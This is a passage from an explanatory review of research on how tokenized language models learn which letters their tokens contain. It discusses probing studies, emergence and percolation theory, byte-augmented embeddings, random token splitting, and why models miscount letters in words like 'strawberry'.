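Sato and Sasano attribute the difference of 30.2 points in the upper row to spelling constraints. They argue that earlier pieces of a word limit which letters a later piece can contain, while the first piece has no such limit. But the limits also work in the other direction, since a u is likely to follow "req". With the artificial tokenizer, the easiest letter to detect in word-initial tokens was the last one, which the model could only have learned from what came next. So it is unclear why, with the three-letter tokenizer, the letters of word-initial pieces are detected no better than by guessing. Some of these pieces are also complete words, such as "cat", and their use should reveal at least a little about their letters.

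Grammar may account for some of the 30.2 points. The tokenizer splits "walked" into "wal" and "ked", and "looked" into "loo" and "ked", so the model can learn that "ked" often marks the past tense.

They attribute the 25.2-point gap between the two tokenizers at the start of words to merge rules. The choice of tokens could also explain part of the gap, because BPE keeps common strings, including many short words and prefixes, while the three-letter tokenizer keeps whatever three letters come first. The experiment shows that later pieces reveal a good deal about their letters even when the cuts don't, but exactly how much each cause contributes is uncertain.

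### Meaning and grammar

Some words that share letters also share part of their meaning. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" relate to sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" to holding. A probe that has learned that "slip" and "slide" contain an l could predict that "slope" does too, because its embedding is similar.

Sato and Sasano measured this effect in the whole-word model by changing how they divided words between the probe's training and test sets. They grouped the words by the letter before the one they were testing for. When testing for l, for example, they put the words with "sl" all in the training set or all in the test set. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3% with this grouping, and to 57.8% when they grouped words by the letter after the tested one instead.

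These drops may overstate the importance of the link between sound and meaning in words like "slip" and "slope". The grouping also keeps forms of the same word together, such as "slide", "slides" and "sliding", because they share "sl". Unless the baseline already did this, part of the drop comes from keeping these forms together.

To test the role of grammar, Sato and Sasano trained models on text without word endings. Lemmatization, which reduces words to their dictionary form (for example, "walked" to "walk"), gave an accuracy of 58.2%. Stemming, which also removes endings that form new words, such as "ly" and "ful", gave 57.3%. They report these results as drops of 3.0 and 3.9 points from the whole-word baseline, but they also say they trained a BPE tokenizer for these models. If so, the right baseline would be 66.7%, and the drops would be 8.5 and 9.4 points. Removing endings also changes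 the test, because it takes away letters that are especially easy to predict, such as the "s" in plurals.

Kaushal and Mahowald had earlier proposed grammar as a source of spelling knowledge. For example, about 12% of words in American English contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. To test how well grammar alone predicts spelling, they gave a classifier only a token's grammatical labels, such as "adverb" or "name of a person", and had it predict which letters the token contained. With labels from spaCy, a standard language-processing program, it scored an F1 of 52.3, compared with 49.7 for random labels. With labels that they predicted from GPT-J's embeddings, it scored 61.2. This last score may overstate the role of grammar, because the classifier received a probability for every label, and these probabilities could carry other information from the embeddings.

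The averages might also contain the same mistake as the paper's headline scores, which seem to be for z only. But the paper's scores for twelve individual letters average about 54 and 59, which leads to the same conclusion. Grammar helped most with s and y, as expected from plurals and adverbs, and hardly at all with letters like b and m. With GPT-J's full embeddings, s had only a slight advantage, so most of their information about letters must come from sources other than grammar.

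Models use grammar when they spell, sometimes wrongly. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) tested image generators that had to write a given word on a sign. Generators that read their prompts through T5, a subword model from Google, added a regular ending to 23 common irregular verbs in 11% of the images, for example turning "fought" into "fighted". Generators that read the prompt as bytes never made this error. The subword model had apparently encoded "fight" and "past tense" and filled in the usual ending.

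Meaning and grammar reveal little about the spelling of many other words. The forum post *The “spelling miracle”* gives the example of "Phoenix", which GPT-3 can spell. GPT-3 associates the word with a city and a mythical bird, but neither suggests how to spell it, except that some classical names have similar parts, such as "Phoebe" and "Felix".

### Different splits of the same word

Kaushal and Mahowald also propose that models learn spelling because tokenizers split the same word in different ways. GPT-J's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" after a space, but without the space it splits the word into "d" and "ictionary". It splits "dictionaries" after a space into "diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". A model would predict text better if it treated all these sequences as forms of one word. It could learn each connection separately,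 but knowing how the tokens are spelled would also let it handle splits it had never seen.

Such variation is common. Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, for 466 frequent words, mostly of eight or more letters. They found that each word was split into tokens in about 213 different ways on average. Most of these came from misspellings and variants, since the correctly spelled word had fewer than 20 on average. Newer tokenizers also split words inconsistently. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) list 16 ways "strawberry" can appear, with different capitals and preceding characters, and GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens across them. They see this variety mainly as a burden, because the model has to learn the same spelling many times.

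Kaushal and Mahowald then tested whether more variation leads to more knowledge of letters. They used CBOW, an older method that learns one vector per token by predicting each token from those around it. In some versions, they replaced the usual split of randomly chosen words with another valid one. "Schematics", for example, normally becomes sche, mat, ics, but could become schema, tics or schematic, s. The probe's F1 scores were:

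| Tokenizer | Share of words chosen for random splitting | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-J | None | 63.2 |
| GPT-J | 5% | 66.0 |
| GPT-J | 10% | 65.6 |
| GPT-J | 20% | 64.2 |
| GPT-J | 50% | 62.3 |

A little variation helped, but a lot didn't. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that with too many splits, each token appears too rarely in a small training text. The differences are small but held across repeated runs. The scores also agree with Sato and Sasano's finding that subword vectors contain more information about letters than whole-word vectors do.

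The experiment supports the claim that varied splits increase this information, but not the proposed reason. CBOW has no layers that could work out a new split from the letters of its pieces. It only gives similar vectors to tokens with similar neighbours. Random splits put "schema" and "schematic" in the same contexts, which alone could make their vectors more similar and help a probe. A transformer might learn to spell in order to connect different splits, but this experiment can't show that it does.

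*The "spelling miracle"* raises the related objection that the proposal explains why it would be useful for a model to learn spelling, but not how training teaches it to. Merge rules provide a more concrete mechanism that doesn't depend on related words. The probe still detected letters in scrambled text, where words don't reappear in different splits.

### Spelling written out in the training text

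Training text also contains passages that reveal spelling directly. Liu and colleagues list dictionaries with pronunciation guides, alphabetical word lists, typos, and words with dashes or spaces between all their letters. In a transcript, a caller might spell out a surname, and a scanned book contains words hyphenated at the ends of lines. From text like "cat: c a t", a model can learn which single-letter tokens go with the token for "cat", even though it receives only numbers.

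Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they did not rule out such sources. Their substitution test may have disrupted these sources by accident. If the text spells out "cat" and every item gets a new random spelling, the listed letters no longer match the new spelling of "cat". Alphabetical lists also lose their order. The drop of 11.2 points for whole words could therefore come partly from the loss of written-out spellings, although Sato and Sasano attribute it to links between form and meaning. Measuring the two effects separately would require removing such passages from the training text and leaving the rest unchanged.

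Kaushal and Mahowald checked two of these possibilities indirectly. If models learned letters mainly from alphabetical lists, first letters should be much easier to detect than later ones, but in GPT-J they were only slightly easier. If models learned mainly from common words that text sometimes spells out, such as "t h e", letters in rare tokens should be harder to detect, but they weren't. Neither source is therefore probably the only one. Alphabetical lists may still contribute, since Hiraoka and Inui's classifiers did best on first letters.

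Liu and colleagues trained T5 to spell 10,000 words and tested it on others. When they trained only the part that writes the answer and left the part that reads the word unchanged, the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, spelled 65% of rare words and 66% of the most common words correctly. When they trained the whole model, it spelled 90% of rare words correctly, but only 68% of the most common ones. Rare words consist of several tokens, many of which also appear in the training words. Most of the common words are single tokens that don't appear in the training words, so the model couldn't learn their spelling from the examples. A model that learned spelling this way would need text that spells out nearly every token in its vocabulary, or would have to infer the rest from other sources.

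*The “spelling miracle”* suggests how such inference might work. Suppose a model has learned the spelling of "the" from a passage that spells it out. If "this" often comes shortly after "the" in alphabetical lists, it probably starts the same way. Rhymes in songs and poems could hint at endings, though sometimes wrongly, since "complete" rhymes with "beat" but doesn't end in "eat". The post does not test these ideas, but they partly fit GPT-3's misspellings, which often had the right beginning and ending. Many also sounded right, such as "Nickson" for "Nixon".

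Liu and colleagues found similar errors in images, such as "accomidate" for "accommodate", and suggest that pronunciation guides may have contributed. Ordinary misspellings could have the same effect, because people often misspell words by spelling them as they sound.

Written-out spellings may matter more in larger models than these small experiments suggest. The small nanoGPT's embeddings reveal much less about letters than GPT-J's do, and in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 spelled 999 of 1,000 single-token words correctly. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, spelled at least 99% of English words correctly but only 63% of Thai words. PaLM had trained mostly on English, so the amount of text in a language probably matters. But more text contains more of every kind of clue, so this gap doesn't show which kinds helped.

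Sato and Sasano's probes also read only the embeddings, so they would miss any spellings that a larger model stores in later layers.

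## How late spelling is learned, and whether supplying it helps

The studies of where spelling knowledge comes from mostly tested models after training. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) followed small models during training to find out when they learn which letters their tokens contain. They expected this to happen late, because people rarely write about the letters in a word when any reader can see them. They compare spelling to commonsense facts, which text also tends to leave out because everyone knows them.

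### Tasks on made-up words

They first built vocabularies that give a model no other clues to spelling. Each contained single letters, digits, a space and between 256 and 32,768 made-up words. The words were random strings of letters, such as "qTbe", and all the words in a vocabulary had the same length (four, six or eight letters). Each sentence was 16 words drawn at random. Such text has no grammar or meaning, so a model can't infer a word's letters from how it is used.

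The models learned 19 tasks on these sentences. Seven involve only whole words, such as removing every second word. The other twelve involve letters, such as deleting a given letter or reversing each word. When a task changes a word, the tokenizer splits the changed word into single letters. To reverse "qTbe", for example, the model receives one token and has to write e, b, T, q. In some tasks, the model has to turn letters into a whole token instead. None of the tasks requires counting.

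The basic model had 10 million non-embedding parameters and trained for 750,000 steps on freshly generated examples. An answer counted only if it was completely correct. The researchers considered the ability to have emerged once accuracy passed 0.5%, a threshold that marks the first correct answers rather than mastery of the task.

The models learned the whole-word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. With 8,192 four-letter words, the basic model never reached this rise, but larger models did. The table shows the results for four-letter words, and its last column is for models with an extra module that reads each token's letters.

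| Words in vocabulary | Parameters | Onset, tokens only (steps) | Onset, with letters (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Exact scoring probably makes the learning look more sudden than it is. To reverse a sentence of 16 four-letter words, a model has to get 64 letters right. If it gets each letter right independently with probability q, it gets the whole sentence right with probability q⁶⁴, which is about 0.5% when q is 92% and about 50% when q is 99%. With eight-letter words there are 128 letters, and q has to reach about 96% before accuracy passes 0.5%, so longer tokens would delay the onset even if the model learned each letter just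 as quickly. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves but note that it correlates with more gradual measures such as log-probabilities.

The training tasks mentioned letters constantly, so a lack of exposure can't explain why the models were slow to learn spelling. Each step used 64 examples of 16 words, and 12 of the 19 tasks involve letters, so about 650 words per step appeared in a letter task. With 8,192 words in the vocabulary, each word appeared in a letter task about once every 13 steps, or some 59,000 times in 750,000 steps. Not every letter task spells out every word, but the basic model still had thousands of chances to learn each spelling.

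Part of the reason may be a low learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the model. Cosma and colleagues used 0.00001. Rabe and colleagues, whose models had 44 to 816 million parameters, found that rates between 0.0007 and 0.005 worked best. The two setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a different learning rate would probably change the number of steps to onset.

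### Spelling as a graph

To explain why the onset depends on the vocabulary, Cosma and colleagues use a theory from *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024). Lubana and colleagues trained models on an artificial language in which entities, such as "man" or "lawyer", have properties, such as "tall" or "walks". Each entity belongs to a class and can have any of that class's properties. The training data can be drawn as a graph with entities on one side, properties on the other, and a link between each entity and property that appear together.

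With few links, the graph consists of many small clusters. As links are added at random, the clusters join, and at a critical number of links one large cluster forms. Physicists call this transition percolation. If the model has seen text that describes both a man and a lawyer as tall, and text in which a man walks, then "lawyer" and "walks" are in the same cluster, and the model can infer that lawyers walk too. Past the critical point, it can make many such inferences at once.

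The critical number follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are n entities and m properties, and each possible link exists with probability p. An entity then has p × m links on average, and a property has p × n. Going from an entity to its properties and back to other entities therefore multiplies the number of nodes reached by about p²nm. A cluster keeps growing if this factor is above 1, so the critical probability is 1/√(nm). There are nm possible links, so

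critical number of links = nm / √(nm) = √(nm).

In the main experiment of Lubana and colleagues, each class had 90 entities and 1,800 properties. The critical number of links is about 402 out of a possible 162,000. When they varied the number of properties, the point at which the model began to generalise was roughly proportional to the square root of that number, as the theory predicts.

Cosma and colleagues replace entities with tokens and properties with letters. For a vocabulary of V tokens with k letters each, they predict an onset proportional to √(V × k). This square root is about 181 for 8,192 tokens of four letters and 512 for 32,768 tokens of eight letters, so the onset should come about 2.8 times as late in the second case.

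Doubling only the vocabulary should delay the onset by a factor of √2, or 1.41. In the table above, the factor was 1.44 for the model with 45 million parameters and 1.36 for the one with 150 million. Both are close to the prediction and well below the factor of two that would result if the time needed were proportional to the number of words. But a fixed period for learning the tasks, followed by a period proportional to the vocabulary, would also give a factor below two. For the 45-million-parameter model, 100,000 steps plus 80,000 for every 8,192 words gives exactly the observed 180,000 and 260,000. Cosma and colleagues show that dividing the steps by √(V × k) makes the learning curves for several vocabulary sizes line up, but they do not compare this formula with others.

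### Are letters like properties?

Cosma and colleagues conclude that learning a token's letters is not fundamentally different from learning a concept's properties. The scaling supports this, but the theory fits their experiment less well than it fits the original one.

Their formula uses k, the number of letters in one token, where the original theory uses m, the number of different properties. There are 52 different letters, counting capitals, and that number doesn't depend on k. Treating "has a q in first position" as a property fixes this. There are then 52 × k properties, and the critical number becomes √(52 × V × k), which grows in the same way as their formula.

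A more serious problem is that the made-up words have no classes. The model can't infer the other letters of "qTbe" from its first letter, as it could infer that a tall lawyer can probably also walk. It has to learn every letter of every word separately, and a large cluster in the graph doesn't let it infer letters it hasn't learned. With 8,192 four-letter words, 181 links would cover under 1% of the 32,768 letters. Even with the repaired formula, the share would be about 4%.

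The theory also doesn't explain the timing. A single training step contains far more than 181 links between words and letters, so the model encounters the critical number almost immediately. The number of links learned might matter instead, but the theory doesn't specify how fast a model learns them. It also has no term for model size, although the larger models in the table reached the onset much earlier.

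Not every task in Lubana and colleagues' experiments followed the square root. When the model had to put scrambled sentences in order, the onset scaled with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties would delay it eightfold instead of twofold. The researchers can't yet explain this. Many of the letter tasks also involve rearranging a sequence, so it isn't clear that the square root applies to them.

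The comparison with properties may suit real words better than the made-up ones. Real words with the same root or grammatical role often share letters, so a model that knows how some are spelled could infer letters in others. The experiments on random words can't test this.

### How much text reveals about spelling

Cosma and colleagues state their argument about missing letters in terms of mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another and is zero if the two are independent. They argue that the mutual information between a word and its spelling is high, because each determines the other, while the mutual information between the spelling and the surrounding text is close to zero in practice.

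The second claim can't be right as defined. If every word has one spelling and every spelling belongs to one word, then

I(X; C) = I(X; W),

and the text around a word reveals a good deal about which word it is. Language models depend on this. After "the capital of France is", both the word "Paris" and its five letters are easy to predict for anyone who can spell. What a subword model lacks is the list that connects token numbers to letters, and I(X; C) doesn't measure how much the text reveals about that list.

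Ordinary text reveals some of how tokens are spelled, since Itzhak and Levy's probe could spell unseen tokens from their embeddings, and Llama 3 could spell most of its tokens in Hiraoka and Inui's tests. Cosma and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that tokenization makes tokens and their characters statistically independent. The published version omits this but keeps the claim that tokens carry close to zero information about their characters.

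Cosma and colleagues also ran the letter tasks on sentences from Wikipedia, with the tokenizers of GPT-2 (about 50,000 tokens) and Llama 2 (32,000). The basic model did not learn which letters the tokens contain. But it has only 10 million parameters and had already failed with 8,192 made-up words, so this is weak evidence about larger models. They expect the problem to grow as developers adopt larger vocabularies. Vocabulary size alone doesn't determine how well real models spell, though, since Amber spelled poorly despite its small vocabulary.

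### Starting with embeddings that can spell

Models might need less training if they were given spelling instead of having to work it out for themselves. Itzhak and Levy tested this by training random embeddings together with their probe until the embeddings encoded how each token is spelled. They used these as the initial embedding table of a new RoBERTa Large model, which they trained to fill in hidden words in English Wikipedia. An otherwise identical model started with random embeddings.

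Both models trained for 24 hours, or about 16,000 steps. After the first 1,000 steps, their losses on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01. Itzhak and Levy suggest that the model may quickly learn as much about spelling as it needs to predict text.

The two studies measure different things, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the late onset in Cosma and colleagues' experiments. A model needs all the letters of a word to reverse it, but rarely needs all the letters of the surrounding words to predict a hidden one. It could therefore know enough about spelling for prediction long before it can complete a letter task.

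Training could also change the embeddings. If the spelling information in the initial vectors didn't help much with prediction, later updates could have overwritten it. The experiment shows that starting with spelling information makes little difference, but permanent access to letters might still help.

### Adding letters to every embedding

Rabe and colleagues gave models permanent access by changing how they compute embeddings. Besides the usual row for each token, their model has a vector for each of the 256 possible bytes. To embed "cat", it looks up the vectors for c, a and t, rotates each by an amount that depends on its position in the token, adds them and rescales the sum. It then averages the result with the ordinary embedding:

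embedding = ½ × (token vector + scaled sum of rotated byte vectors).

The rotation lets the model distinguish "stop" from "post". The method uses only the first 16 bytes of a token, and it adds almost no computation because everything after the embedding stays the same.

Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models, from 44 to 816 million parameters, on the same web text in the same order, one with this change and one without. They tuned the learning rate for the ordinary models and used it for both. At the largest size, the change lowered the loss per token from 2.912 to 2.897. The difference is small, but loss falls slowly with more compute, so the ordinary models would need about 8% more compute to match it. The advantage stayed about the same across model sizes and persisted with longer training. When they trained a 106-million-parameter model on ten times as much data, the difference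 in loss shrank from 0.025 to 0.021, but the estimated saving in compute rose from 9.8% to 12.5%.

The largest model with the change also did better than the one without it on 16 of 19 standard benchmarks, though many of the scores were very low. It counted a given letter correctly in 27.4% of words, up from 12.6%, and correctly named the letter at a given position in 16.2%, up from 10.3%. Neither model could reverse a word, and both usually wrote it forwards.

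Better spelling seems the obvious explanation for the lower loss, but most of the gain remained when the spellings were wrong. Rabe and colleagues trained several altered versions of the largest model:

| Version | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 2.912 | – |
| Token vector and spelling | 2.897 | 0.015 |
| Same, without letter order | 2.899 | 0.013 |
| Same, with another token's spelling | 2.901 | 0.011 |
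| Same, with only the first character | 2.907 | 0.005 |
| Token vector and one vector shared by all tokens | 2.912 | 0.000 |
| Spelling only, no token vector | 2.915 | −0.003 |

In the fourth version, each token received the spelling of a randomly chosen token, so the letters gave no information about the token they were attached to. This version still kept 0.011 of the 0.015 improvement. So at most about 0.004 depends on having the right letters, and a difference that small could partly be chance.

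Rabe and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps rare tokens benefit from sharing vectors with common ones. A rare token's own row seldom changes during training, but the byte vectors in its embedding change whenever any token with those bytes appears, whether or not the bytes match the rare token's real spelling. A single vector shared by all tokens doesn't help, so the benefit would have to come from sharing different vectors with different tokens.

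This also helps reconcile the two studies. Itzhak and Levy supplied correct spellings but left the embedding table as it was, so their model could not gain from shared byte vectors. If correct letters alone improve the loss by only about 0.004, the gain would be hard to see between losses that agree to within 0.01. The two studies' losses aren't on quite the same scale, because one model fills in hidden words and the other predicts the next token. Still, both results fit the view that correct spelling does little for ordinary prediction. Repeating Itzhak and Levy's experiment with permanent byte vectors, once with correct spellings and once with shuffled ones, would test this more directly.

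The letter tasks are different, since the share of correct counts more than doubled while the loss fell by only 0.5%. Rabe and colleagues report letter scores only for the ordinary model and the full version, so it isn't certain that the correct letters caused this gain. However, shuffled spellings are very unlikely to help a model count letters.

### Looking up letters in later layers

The module Cosma and colleagues added to their models keeps each token's letters separate instead of mixing them into one vector. A small one-layer transformer processes the letters and their positions in the token. The main model still takes in and outputs whole tokens, but attention in every layer gives each token access to its own letters and those of earlier tokens. The letters of later tokens are hidden because they would give away the answer.

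The module has about 1 million parameters. With it, the basic model with 8,192 words, which otherwise did not reach the onset at all, reached it after 77,000 steps, slightly earlier than an ordinary model with 150 million parameters. A module one-eighth as wide as the main model worked about as well as larger ones. When only one layer had access to the letters, a middle layer worked best. The module also worked on the Wikipedia sentences on which the ordinary model had failed.

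Cosma and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the module removes the effect of vocabulary size on the letter tasks. When the vocabulary doubled, the onset stayed at 53,000 steps in the 45-million-parameter model, but rose from 77,000 to 110,000 in the smallest model and from 20,000 to 45,000 in the largest.

With 8,192 words, the 45-million-parameter model needed 180,000 steps when it couldn't look up letters, but 53,000 when it could look up every letter. So perhaps 30% of the original time went into learning the tasks themselves, and the rest was due to the letters being hidden. These models were trained only on the 19 tasks, so the results don't show whether the module would improve a general language model.

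### Splitting tokens at random

A model can also learn more about spelling without any change to its architecture if the tokenizer splits the same word in different ways during training. Kudo's subword regularization does this for unigram tokenizers by sampling from the possible splits according to their probabilities. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues introduced in 2020, randomly skips some merges, so a word sometimes stays in smaller pieces.

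*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler method. It applies the ordinary tokenizer, then repeatedly picks a random token and tries to replace it with two tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same string. "Strawberry" might become "straw" and "berry", and a later round might split "berry" again. By default, it makes one attempt for every ten tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens grows to at most 1,100. This gives the model evidence that "strawberry" and the pair "straw", "berry" belong in the same contexts, and some splits go down to single letters.

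The StochasTok paper trained 50-million-parameter models on web text, using standard splits, BPE-dropout or StochasTok. It then fine-tuned all of them, using only standard splits, on multiple-choice questions such as which of four words contains the most n's or ends with "ad". The StochasTok model quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy, the model trained on standard splits did not, and the BPE-dropout model fell in between. StochasTok did not lower scores on ordinary language benchmarks, and it worked at splitting rates that differed by a factor of ten. A 275-million-parameter model showed a similar benefit.

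The StochasTok model had learned more than the format of the questions. In one test, the fine-tuning questions used substrings at most half as long as the answer word, and the test questions used longer ones. The StochasTok model still answered almost perfectly, whereas the standard model did noticeably worse than on the familiar kind of question. In the StochasTok model, the vectors for different splits of the same word also moved closer together from layer to layer, which didn't happen in the standard model.

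Sims and colleagues list several practical advantages of StochasTok over BPE-dropout, including that it needs less computation and works with any tokenizer. They also argue that BPE-dropout can produce tokens outside the original vocabulary, because BPE deletes intermediate pieces that no longer occur in the training text. But BPE doesn't always delete these pieces, since GPT-2's vocabulary still contains some.

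StochasTok also works on a model that has already been trained. Sims and colleagues took a 50-million-parameter model that had trained for 30,000 steps on standard splits and trained it for 2,000 more on random splits. After fine-tuning, it answered the letter questions almost perfectly. GPT-2 improved considerably after 7,000 extra steps with random splits, but not after the same number with standard splits. At least in these small models, a short period of random splits made up for much of what ordinary training had left out. All the tests were in English. The models answered the letter questions only after fine-tuning on similar ones, so it is unclear how much random splitting would help a model without that fine-tuning.

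## Counting and locating letters

A model can often spell "strawberry" correctly and still give the wrong number of r's. To answer directly, it has to recover the letters in each token, find the r's, keep a tally across the tokens and report the total. Tokenization hides the letters needed for the first step, but the model can make mistakes in the other steps even when every letter is visible.

Counting doesn't require the full spelling. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

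r's in "strawberry" = r's in "straw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 2 = 3.

A vocabulary is finite, so a model could store how often each letter occurs in each token and add up the counts for the tokens in a text. For 26 letters and 200,000 tokens, that would be 5.2 million small numbers, few compared with the billions of parameters in a large model. Tokenization therefore doesn't rule out exact counting, but the model still has to learn these numbers and how to add them during training.

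Locating a letter takes more information than counting it, because the model needs the length of every earlier token and the order of letters within the token that contains it. The last r in "strawberry" is the ninth letter of the word because "straw" has five letters and the r is the fourth letter of "berry". The tokens "stop" and "post" give the same count for any letter, but their letters are in different positions.

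### Separating the letters

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested how much the split matters. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked how many a's each contained. Without separators, the tokenizer usually joins two to four letters into a token. Spaces or commas put each letter in a different token, often together with the separator, and quotation marks with commas give each letter a token of its own. The model either answered directly or wrote down a running count first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 1,000 strings for each length range:

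| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 20–30 letters, direct | 20–30 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| a b b a | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 |
| a, b, b, a | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 |

When the model wrote down a running count, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy on the longer strings from 9.1% to 81.6%. But accuracy on these strings stayed below 20% in every format when the model answered directly, because it couldn't keep the tally even with the letters separated. Zhang and colleagues explain that counting items one by one takes more steps as the string gets longer, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Writing down the running count lets the model continue from its last result.

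The errors also suggest that the way a string is split into tokens affects the count. On plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, GPT-4o mini's wrong answers were all too low, as one would expect if it missed letters inside tokens such as "abaa". When each letter had its own token, most wrong answers were too low by one to three.

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CHARBENCH*, object that separators not only change the split but also add noise, make the text less like the model's training data and lengthen the input. The noise and unfamiliar text would normally lower accuracy, so they can't easily explain the gain. A longer input gives the model more positions in which to compute, but this hardly helped with direct answers on the longer strings. Separators might still help a model keep its place while it writes a running count, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish this from the benefit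 of visible letters.

Their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that the separators have some effect on accuracy beyond splitting the string. When the model kept a running count on strings of 30 to 40 letters, it counted the a's correctly in 50.6% of plain strings, 91.4% of those with commas and 87.3% of those with quotation marks. If only the split mattered, quotation marks should have worked at least as well as commas. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens made the reasoning too long.

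GPT-4o mini also counted rare letters better than common ones. In strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e, with quotation marks around each letter, it counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e only 51.9%. Both letters were split into tokens the same way, so the split can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors of common letters contain more information that interferes with counting, such as the fact that "a" is also a word.

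Tests on random strings probably exaggerate how much trouble models have with the letters in ordinary words. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained probes to read letter counts from the vectors of Qwen 2.5, and the probes did better on normal words than on random letters. A model has had many more chances to learn the spelling of "berry" than of "abaa".

### Words without separators

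Uzan and Pinter left the words unchanged and looked for properties that predict a model's errors. CharBench, their benchmark, draws on more than 10,000 English words of 4 to 10 letters, with each length about equally common. They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024. Positions start from 0:

| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
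| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the order of the tasks is consistent with locating letters requiring more information than counting them. Counting a given letter may also look easier than it is, because most letters in a short word occur only once and a model that usually answers "1" can do well. Mistral 7B counted letters correctly in 71.7% of cases, compared with 61.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but found only 15.9% of last positions. Its accuracy also fell more sharply than any other model's as the true count rose. Uzan and Pinter suspect that scores are also high because developers trained their models on this kind of question after it became famous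 in 2024.

The tokenizer alone doesn't determine how well a model does. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini use the same one, but GPT-4o found 63.1% of last positions and GPT-4o mini found 27.1%.

For each task, Uzan and Pinter calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of the word and its tokens. A negative number means that accuracy falls as the property increases. These are the averages for the seven models:

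| Property | Count a letter | Count different letters | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Average token length | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Length of the token with the letter | – | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

When models counted a given letter, the length of the word and the true count mattered more than the number of tokens. When they located a letter, the length of the token containing it also mattered. In GPT-4o, token length had the strongest correlation with correct answers, at −0.25 for first positions and −0.26 for last positions. Averaged over all the models, however, the best predictor was the correct position for first positions and word length for last positions. A correlation of −0.26 is weak,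 accounting for less than 7% of the variation in correct answers.

The case against tokenization as a cause of counting errors rests on rather coarse measures. For the counting tasks, Uzan and Pinter used only the number of tokens and their average length. They didn't calculate the length of the token containing the letter for these tasks, where the letters to count can be in several tokens.

### What correlations can't show

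These correlations come from comparing words that the same tokenizer split differently, so they don't show how well the model would count if it had been trained with another tokenizer.

Word frequency can hide the effect of tokenization because tokenizers split rare words more than common ones. A model might spell common words better because it has seen them more often, but also find letters more easily in short tokens. These two effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation between the number of tokens and accuracy even though the split matters.

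The comparison also covers only a narrow range, because every model in CharBench uses subword tokens, which obscure some of the letters in nearly every word. A tokenizer that gave each letter its own token would remove this problem for all words and change the sequences the model learns from throughout training. Comparing two-token words with three-token words therefore provides little evidence about the effects of such a change.

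Training models with different inputs is a more direct test. Rabe and colleagues added spelling to the embeddings without changing the tokens, and the share of correct counts more than doubled. Missing spelling information was therefore probably one obstacle for these small models. But the model with spelling still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, so it must have had other problems too.

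### When the right count doesn't reach the answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems inside the network. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models had to give it immediately. Most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Before instruction tuning, the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

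Yet a probe could read the right count from the vector at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so some of the information seems to get lost before reaching that point.

Datta and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. When the Qwen model answered wrongly, its last two layers shifted about 21 percentage points of probability away from the correct count. The researchers conclude that these layers suppress the right answer. But they measured this only on wrong answers, which the last layers will tend to favour whatever the cause of the error. They found stronger evidence by copying vectors between prompts.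 When they replaced the output of one attention head in the last layer with its output from a prompt that the model had handled correctly, the correct answer became less likely.
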